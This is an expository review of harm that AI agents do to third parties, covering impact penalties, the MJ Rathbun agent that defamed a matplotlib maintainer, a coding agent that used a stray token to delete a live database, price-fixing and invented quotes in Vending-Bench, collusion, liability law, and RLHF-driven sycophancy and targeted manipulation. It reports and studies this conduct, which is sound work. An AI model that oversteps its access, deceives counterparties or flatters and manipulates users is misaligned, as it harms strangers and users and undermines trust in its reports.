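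*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Krakovna and colleagues' work as a forerunner of its own attempt to train agents to avoid harmful tool use, so the idea is still in use. But most of these methods still check whether an action is reversible or forbidden, not whom it affects. Even *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a new test of side effects in office work, checks what the user authorised and does not measure how badly anyone was harmed.

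### The missing people

In the six-square room, breaking the vase carries the same penalty whether it is a family heirloom or has been thrown away. Lindner and colleagues show the same problem with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The system will choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if the weight is high and produces the toxic waste if it is low.

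The penalties also measure effects on the agent's own options. Relative reachability counts the states the agent can still reach, and attainable utility counts the goals it could still pursue, so an injury to a bystander matters only if it changes what the agent can do. In one of Turner and colleagues' five worlds, the agent could bump into a person on its way to the goal. They deducted 2 points for this, the same as for pushing a box into a corner. A test that scores both outcomes equally can't show whether an agent treats them differently, though the deduction only marked a failed test and was not a judgement about what people are worth.

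Safety researchers knew about this gap. Amodei and colleagues called side effects a proxy for the real concern, harm to others, and wrote that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They wanted agents to understand the interests of everyone around them, but thought practical systems that could do this were a long way off. Penalizing change was attractive because it didn't require knowing anyone's preferences.

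Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people into the objective directly. In one version of their method, the agent maximises:

α₁ × its own reward + Σ αᵢ × the expected reward of person i

Each α is a "caring coefficient", which sets how much one party counts. In one simulation, two agents each need the only key to a workshop. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish its task and scores −123. With a caring coefficient of just over 0.011, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90. With a coefficient above 1, it lets the other agent go first.

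The six-square room shows how this differs from an impact measure. Suppose a colleague is working beside the lower middle square and loses 5 points' worth of concentration if the robot passes. Nothing lasting has changed, so relative reachability ignores the interruption. The considerate robot has no impact penalty but counts the colleague and the vase's owner:

| Situation | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | What the robot does |
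|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is rubbish | 8 | 1 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| Its owner would lose 20 points | −12 | 1 | 0 | Goes around it |
| Same, but the colleague counts double | −12 | −4 | 0 | Stays where it is |

A robot that uses relative reachability cannot distinguish between the three situations, and with β at 10 it would go around the vase each time. In the first situation, it would disturb someone to protect an object that nobody wants.

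The right choice is less clear when the vase's value is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that it is an heirloom, the expected loss is 2 points, so the short route scores 6 and the robot breaks the vase. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a worst-case version, in which the robot would plan as if the vase were an heirloom and go around it. Both versions take the owner's interests into account, but they differ in how much risk they let the owner bear.

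### Whose interests, and who decides

To use this method, a designer has to decide who counts, find out what they want and choose how much weight to give each of them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has a list of people's possible preferences and how likely each one is. They suggest the list could come from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try to build one. These methods could easily miss anyone who seldom meets the agent, such as a stranger whose name appears in one of a user's emails. In an earlier approach by Bussmann and colleagues, the agent imagines swapping places with the other party, which works only if both want roughly the same things.

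Choosing the weights is no easier, because helping one person can harm another and, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, people's gains and losses have no common scale. In one of their examples, an agent that gives heavy weight to a neighbour's garden builds a fence around it, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. They also describe a version that prioritises whoever would be worst off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, but no experiment can show that this is fairer than adding up everyone's gains and losses. They warn that someone could deliberately set the weights to harm people.

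AI ethics researchers have methods for parts of this problem. They can ask affected people which harms matter to them before anyone writes an objective. They can report losses separately for each group, as *Gender Shades* did with error rates. They also study contestability, which is how people can challenge a system's decisions. Third parties have few ways to do so, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). None of these methods produces a caring coefficient, so someone would still have to turn what people said into something an agent can use, and that would require both communities.

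The legal analysis in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that aligning an agent with a single user fails to account for harm to third parties. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) records whether agents' proposed actions show attention to other people, but not whether that attention was appropriate.

### Raji and Dobbe's objection

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe make the strongest criticism of the whole approach from the ethics side. They argue that safety research assumes a well-meaning designer who overlooked something, when in practice the people who control a system may know that it will harm others and go ahead because they benefit. They cite the case of Netflix, whose customers sued after a competition to improve its recommendations exposed their private records. The customers could sue because American law protects video records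 unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have given way otherwise.

They also point to harm that occurs before an agent acts. Building a model can involve paying workers badly to label disturbing material, collecting millions of photographs of people's faces, and using enough computing to add to climate change. An impact measure can't prevent any of this because it applies only to what the agent does afterwards.

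Raji and Dobbe's example of unsafe exploration, another of the 2016 problems, is an Uber test car that killed a third party, a woman crossing a road in Arizona, in 2018. The car's software did not identify her, and its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". They conclude that affected communities need a say in what counts as safe and a meaningful way to object. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*.

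The Netflix case doesn't fit the problem that Amodei and colleagues defined very well, because people at the company chose to release the data and no agent caused harm while carrying out a task. This supports Raji and Dobbe's claim that much real harm falls outside the definition, but it doesn't show that work within the definition is useless. Side effects also don't require bad intentions. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that an agent can cause them even when its objective matches what its user wants. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. Better incentives for its manufacturer might have helped, but someone would still have had to work out how a machine can avoid damage that nobody told it to avoid.

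Safety researchers can also reply that they had to simplify the problem to make progress. Krakovna and colleagues admit that their worlds are simplistic, but say that unwanted behaviour would have been harder to isolate in more complex ones. Amodei and colleagues had proposed starting with toy environments and moving to real ones later. The results partly support this approach. Few people would have guessed that penalising a robot for causing change could make it take someone's dinner, and it is better to discover this in a simulation than in the real world.

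But this reply only explains why researchers used grids. It doesn't explain why they left out other people's interests. The worlds in *Be Considerate* are also grids, and some have only two or three agents. Researchers left those interests out more because they wanted a penalty that works without knowing what anyone values. That is a reasonable aim for an agent whose designer can't predict whom it will meet, and a penalty on irreversible actions may still be a sensible default. But such a penalty can't settle a case in which every available action leaves somebody worse off, as with the colleague and the vase.

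## Harm that deployed agents do to third parties

The robots that broke vases in safety research were hypothetical, but by 2026 agents built on language models were working on the open internet and affecting people who had never agreed to deal with them. One agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and the volume of AI-written code is exhausting many others. In simulated markets, agents with a profit target have cheated suppliers and fixed prices. Few tests record whether the victim was the agent's user or a stranger, and the law works badly when the stranger can't find out who ran the agent.

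### What sets these cases apart

A third party is anyone affected by an agent's actions who is neither its user nor its developer or operator. This section covers harm that an agent does to third parties while carrying out a legitimate task. If someone orders an agent to harass a neighbour, that is misuse, and the developer can train the model to refuse. If an agent wipes its user's laptop, the user will notice and complain. When an agent harms a stranger during ordinary work, both safeguards can fail, because the request looks harmless and the user may be satisfied with the result.

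*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, similarly distinguishes tests that give an agent openly harmful instructions from tests in which a harmless request leads to harm.

### The attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires the involvement of a person who understands the new code. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched the web for information about him and published a blog post accusing him of insecurity and prejudice. Some details in the post were invented.

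The agent's anonymous operator came forward a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his account, which lets readers trace the harm step by step.

The operator told the agent to find open-source projects, fix their code and submit the changes, which was a legitimate task. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The agent had its own computer (a virtual machine) and online accounts, and a schedule for checking its messages. After the rejection, it wrote and published the post. The operator said he had neither asked for the post nor read it beforehand, so nothing in the set-up required his approval.

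Shambaugh, the person affected, had no contract with the operator and no way to switch the agent off. The operator had also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. No rule required the operator to check what the agent was doing, so Shambaugh was the first person with a reason to notice.

This version of events depends on the word of an anonymous man with an obvious interest in denying that he ordered the attack. If he did order it, the case is ordinary harassment with a new tool and belongs under misuse. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a reason for caution, noting that much of the supposedly independent behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people. Shambaugh believes the operator, but thinks it matters little whether he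 ordered the attack, because personal attacks are now easy to produce either way. It does matter for prevention, because training a model to refuse requests for defamatory posts does nothing if nobody makes the request.

The damage is hard to measure. Shambaugh at first called the attack ineffectual, then estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. He noticed that this happened mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that it later admitted AI had fabricated. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

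### Two later incidents

In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login details. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The harm was mainly to PocketOS, the agent's user. But any rental business that relied on the database was a third party, though unlike Shambaugh it knew which supplier to blame.

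*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped containment and hacked other companies. The developers were easy to identify, but Stan found that it was legally unclear who was liable. Tracing an agent is therefore necessary for holding someone responsible, but not always enough.

### Costs that volunteers absorb

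Matplotlib adopted its rule about human involvement in response to a wider problem. A proposed change to a project's code, known as a pull request, takes little effort to produce with AI, but a maintainer still has to read it. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors want a busy profile on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to impress employers. They can ask a model to list interesting projects, find faults in them and submit fixes, without using the software.

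In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or something similar. After removing false matches by hand, they were left with 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Two projects received 42% of the total, and one of them received 454.

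Each request was a small burden. The typical one added 33 lines of code and drew one comment from someone other than its author. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had submitted only one. Almost nobody did much harm individually, and a maintainer can undo each submission by closing it, so even an impact measure would register almost no effect from any one of them. The harm is in the total time that volunteers spend on the requests.

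The search misses bad submissions that maintainers close without labelling. Some of the growth may come from more maintainers adopting the label. The count also includes submissions from people who pasted in a chatbot's code themselves, so it reflects the burden of AI-written submissions in general, and the share that comes from autonomous agents is unknown.

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests a much larger problem. Respondents estimated that about one in four submissions was low quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was nearly a third, and maintainers named burnout as their main worry. But the question grouped bad code with AI-written code, some of which is good, and the answers are estimates from people who may feel overwhelmed.

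The burden can also shrink. In 2025 the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, complained that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 he said the worthless reports had stopped and he was getting more and more good ones, almost all written with AI help. Better models are probably part of the reason. But curl also stopped paying people for reporting vulnerabilities, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), and that removed a motive for sending worthless reports.

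Other projects have protected their volunteers by restricting outside contributions. GitHub now lets maintainers limit pull requests to people they have already approved, and *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects that refuse all code from outsiders and use their own agents instead. This shifts part of the harm to a second group of third parties, beginners who wanted to learn by contributing. The task that MJ Rathbun took was one Shambaugh had set aside for such beginners, even though describing it for them took him longer than doing it himself would have.

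### Cheating in a simulated business

Real incidents don't show how often agents behave this way, so researchers also put them in charge of simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. Each model's score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

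In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 compete in a vending simulation. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182.

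TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists some of the methods Claude Opus 5 used to win the test. The model invented quotes from rival suppliers in negotiations, paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It noted that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement.

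These behaviours hurt different people. Inventing a quote cheats a supplier, and withholding a refund cheats a customer. A price truce costs customers money while it lasts, so breaking one hurts the rival but probably helps customers. A single honesty score or a count of broken promises would not show this difference.

More than one model has behaved this way. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had also avoided refunds and coordinated prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in a separate set of business simulations. By contrast, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception or power-seeking by that model.

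Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence that a business choosing agents by profit would end up with dishonest ones. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, both of which would have reduced its earnings regardless of its honesty.

A simulated shop can show only so much about a real one. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* notes that the models knew they were in a simulation, and they may have treated it as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The instructions can also encourage ruthlessness. In an Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's part in that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). So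 at least one recent system card includes a test in which outsiders can lose money.

### Prices and fraud when agents trade

Economists have studied prices more systematically. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compared the prices that competing agents charged with the level expected from ordinary competition. A "patient" agent is one that gives weight to future profits:

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
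|---|---|
| Three patient language-model agents | 36% |
| Four patient language-model agents | 11% |
| Five patient language-model agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One language-model agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |

Collusion was strongest among a few similar, patient agents and almost disappeared with five. This is more reassuring for a market with many different sellers than for a town with three petrol stations that all rent the same pricing agent.

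Agents' instructions and surroundings also affect how they set prices. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which small changes in wording changed the prices that GPT-4 agents charged. In another, sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. They also colluded more under pressure from an authority figure and less under a regulator's oversight. The agents' written reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion, since even the model whose reasoning most faithfully matched its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

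High prices don't prove that agents have formed a cartel, because a cartel also has to punish members who undercut it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes testing for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to change its behaviour for one period, and comparing its rival's response with what the rival does in the original. The distinction matters legally because competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach agents that settle on high prices without any agreement. But customers pay the same either way, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that their welfare depends on the prices they pay.

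In the simulated marketplaces of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), agents undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and a single agent could pose as many sellers offering the same fraudulent goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic does. Sellers got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because the buying agents looked mostly at price. Someone who sends an agent to buy a repair could therefore lose money to another person's agent without either owner intending it.

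### Tests that leave out the victim

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure harm that agents do during legitimate work. *SEAM* tests everyday hazards such as allergies, drug interactions and risks to children. An agent can detect the danger only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own, such as a lunch order on one screen and a guest's allergy on another. *SEAM* found that agents have knowledge of such hazards but go ahead anyway.

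*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers coding agents and mostly concerns damage to files and systems. In 51% of its 150 tasks, the harm involved deleting or overwriting data, and in 58% the agent went beyond the task's scope. Some tasks did both. In one case, an agent let every user of a computer change certain files because its instructions included "no access issues for teammates".

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which examines actions a user has not authorised, comes closest to testing whether agents reveal other people's secrets. One of its categories is a privacy breach, in which sensitive information about a person reaches someone not entitled to it. Its runs last at most five minutes, so it could miss failures that develop over days in an agent like MJ Rathbun. *ATBench* (2026) has a category for damage to reputations and relationships, which would include the attack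 on Shambaugh.

These categories describe the kind of harm but not who suffers it. A privacy breach could expose the user's medical records or a stranger's, and a financial loss could fall on the user or on someone the agent underpaid. A model could therefore improve its score by protecting its user better while treating strangers no better. Researchers could fix this with little extra work by marking each victim as a user, an operator or an outsider and reporting the results separately, much as *Gender Shades* did for skin type and sex. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* tests whether agents consider other people, which is a step in this direction.

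### What ethics researchers predicted

AI ethics researchers discussed this kind of harm early. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) warned of it at FAccT in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, when agents such as AutoGPT had only just appeared. The work came from both communities. David Krueger, who later questioned safety researchers about their insularity, was one of the 22 authors, and Chan acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy.

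Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics that make it more of one. MJ Rathbun had at least three of them:

| Characteristic | Meaning | The case of MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system gets a goal without a method | The operator told it to respond however it wanted |
| Directness of impact | Nobody stands between its action and the effect | The post went online unread |
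| Goal-directedness | It acts as if pursuing a measurable objective | It tried to get its code accepted |
| Long-term planning | Its decisions build on one another over time | It kept to a schedule, but how far it planned is unclear |

Chan and colleagues predicted that many seemingly trivial decisions would slowly add up to harm across society. Their example was a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised rents across the United States. They also expected people to lose control over collective decisions, power to concentrate among those who build the systems, and some harms to come from behaviour nobody had foreseen. They warned that designers might release a system they knew was flawed if other people would bear the damage.

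The first prediction fits the pricing experiments and the flood of pull requests well. There is less evidence about power and collective decisions, which experiments with vending machines cannot test. Chan and colleagues paid less attention to sudden harm to one named individual, which is what happened in the best-known case. They expected the burden to fall often on marginalised people, whereas Shambaugh is a software developer with a widely read blog. But someone without an audience would have found it harder to publicise the attack, so the famous cases are a poor guide to who suffers most.

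Chan and colleagues also answer a common objection from ethics researchers, that calling software an "agent" excuses the people behind it. They reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and that people likewise remain responsible for an AI agent. They leave open how a victim would find those people.

### Who could answer for an agent

Three parties could be responsible: the user who set the task, the business that deployed the agent, and the developer of the underlying model. In MJ Rathbun's case, one man was both user and deployer, and several companies had supplied models. The policy institute interface calls this the "many hands" problem. It points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. That works for cars because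 every car has a manufacturer, but OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, is free, and anyone can install it at home and connect it to whichever model they like.

Developers have accepted some responsibility in their own rules. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the rules Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They compare the model to a contractor who won't violate "safety codes that protect others". They also hold what a model does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what someone told it to do, so an attack is worse if nobody ordered it. But the rules guide the model's behavior and create no duty to a stranger when it behaves badly.

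Blaming an AI agent for the harm it does is becoming harder. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper's similar position on civil lawsuits, that an agent's autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

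All of this helps only if the victim can identify someone to sue. Shambaugh wrote that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent runs on. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook requires only an unverified X account. Shambaugh learned what he did because the operator chose to come forward, but the operator remained anonymous.

Srinivasan (2026), writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring agents to be traceable. This would take an identifier and a log. The identifier would accompany an agent's messages and submissions, and a platform or court could use it to find the operator, as the police use a number plate to find a car's owner. The log would record the instructions, the model's outputs and the actions taken, which could show whether a person had ordered the harm.

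Identifiers and logs are both hard to make work. An operator who wants to stay hidden can remove the identifier from free software, so sites such as GitHub would have to turn away agents without one, and they can't always tell an agent from a person. If they made users prove they were human, ordinary people could lose their anonymity. Logs are useful only if the people responsible keep them properly, and MJ Rathbun's operator had deliberately scattered the record among several companies. A full log would also contain private information about everyone the agent had dealt with.

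### Whether negligence law is enough

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that existing law can deal with most of these harms, and that agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. Under negligence law, a victim wins compensation by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts sometimes apply the Learned Hand test, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

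Suppose an operator could check everything an agent publishes for $50 worth of his time. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of a post that does $20,000 of damage. The expected harm is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200, which is more than the $50 cost of checking, so skipping the check is negligent.

Proving that the operator's carelessness caused the harm is harder, because a careful operator might have missed the problem too. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, where courts can compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. If checking would have stopped the post six times out of ten, the victim would receive 60% of the $20,000 loss, or $12,000.

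Herbosch relies more on product liability for developers. Courts usually treat an AI system's bad outputs as design defects, so the victim must show that a safer design was reasonably possible. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, for which a company is liable even if it was careful. Users would remain responsible when they understood a risk and ignored it. This division has the advantage of putting pressure on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, without making developers pay for every reckless customer.

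However, it serves users better than it serves strangers. Developers can meet part of their duty by warning customers about an agent's limits. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects lawsuits over missing warnings, for example when a vendor fails to tell deployers about the risks of autonomous operation (*Agentic AI Part II*). A stranger never sees the warning and can't decline to take part. Herbosch also thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk so that useful tools reach the market. Unless a public fund pays, the injured person bears that part of the loss.

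In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties, since a careful company could then cause harm and owe nothing. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, found in December that essential gaps remained, especially for model developers. Herbosch accepts that victims often lack the evidence and expertise to prove their case. The European Union considered helping them by presuming that a proven fault had caused the harm, but did not adopt the idea. A separate EU directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software strictly liable, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*.

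The argument for ordinary negligence law is weakest when nobody can trace the agent, and Herbosch's reasoning about incentives shows why. A company will skip a precaution if it costs more than the claims it expects to pay. In the example above, the operator faces $200 in expected claims, so it has good reason to spend $50 on checking. If victims can identify operators only one time in ten, the expected claims fall to $20. Checking is still worth far more to society than it costs, but it no longer saves the operator money.

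This matters more in the United States because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). When the article appeared in October, members of Congress were drafting bills, but experts doubted that existing law covered agents that act against their instructions. Identifiers would make lawsuits more practical for someone in Shambaugh's position, but they would do little for the maintainers of the project with 454 unwanted pull requests, who would have to sue hundreds of people over a few minutes of lost time each.

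## How training produces flattery, and why vulnerable users can get more of it

A person whom a chatbot flatters may be pleased with it and see no reason to complain, unlike a third party whom it harms. Chatbots are sycophantic partly because companies train them on people's approval. In one set of simulations, this kind of training taught a model to encourage harmful behaviour in a small group of susceptible users while treating everyone else well. Developers can reduce sycophancy a great deal, but several of the remedies make models cold or stubborn.

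### How a small preference grows

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, usually followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

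Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a model's tendency to agree with false beliefs. They use two standard formulas:

chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × r)

Here r is an answer's reward, and β is how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards.

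Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure flu. Before RLHF, the model agrees 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. Agreement therefore gets ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405 more reward than correction under the first formula. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405β), or 1.5^β, under the second formula. If β is 5, the odds rise to 0.25 × 7.6 = 1.9, so the model now agrees 65% of the time.

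| Raters who prefer agreement | Model agrees before RLHF | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

Training amplifies whatever the ratings favour, so if raters slightly prefer answers that correct the false belief, the trained model will hardly ever agree with it. The example is simplified, because it gives every agreeing answer the same reward and assumes that training follows the second formula exactly, when real training only approximates it.

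Shapira and colleagues also tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreement or correction. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then had the reward models score them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The same training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

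They suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone with a misconception will tend to like answers that share it. They did not test this, but a user who presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is rating an answer to their own prompt.

### What the 2023 tests and ratings showed

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later work. It tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet if asked. They also backed down when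 a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out why, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of their choices, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. Even a six-point effect can matter, since it is close to the 55% row in the table above.

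The evidence that RLHF then amplified this preference was mixed. Biased praise and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, repetition of mistakes decreased. Some sycophancy also existed before reinforcement learning began.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find where one kind of flattery comes from. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. Further training includes learning from example answers as well as from ratings, so the result doesn't show that ratings alone cause this behavior.

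### How much current models flatter

Early tests mostly used questions with a right answer, but people also ask chatbots for personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects a user's self-image when criticism would be more useful. In one example, a user had left bags of rubbish hanging in a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up.

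Cheng and colleagues compared eight models' replies to requests for advice with human replies. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the top comment blamed the poster, the models still sided with the poster in 42% of cases.

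Comforting someone isn't always flattery, so some of these figures overstate the problem. A later version of ELEPHANT also measures behavior that is harder to excuse as kindness. It presents the same quarrel from each person's side in turn and counts how often the model tells both people they are in the right.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this version on newer models. They compared the apps that the public uses with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four of the test's measures:

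| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models flattered users more in their public apps than through the API, which is what researchers usually test. DeepSeek was the exception because its app sided with both people in a quarrel only 43% of the time, compared with 82% through the API. Companies often give their apps extra instructions to be friendly, which might explain the pattern, but Klem and Peters could not isolate the cause.

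Longer conversations reveal sycophancy that a test with a single question would miss. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who keeps pressing a point over five messages. Eight current models were sycophantic in between 26% of these conversations (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra near the bottom at 27%. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply. These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that had already made a DeepSeek model fail.

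Researchers now have several benchmarks for sycophancy but no agreed standard. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of the eight models they tested, although it had been the most sycophantic model tested on an earlier benchmark.

### A model that learned whom to encourage

Users' ratings cost a company nothing, and they come from the people it wants to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what could happen if a company trained a model directly on these ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely.

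| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it at first | Leave out the risks |
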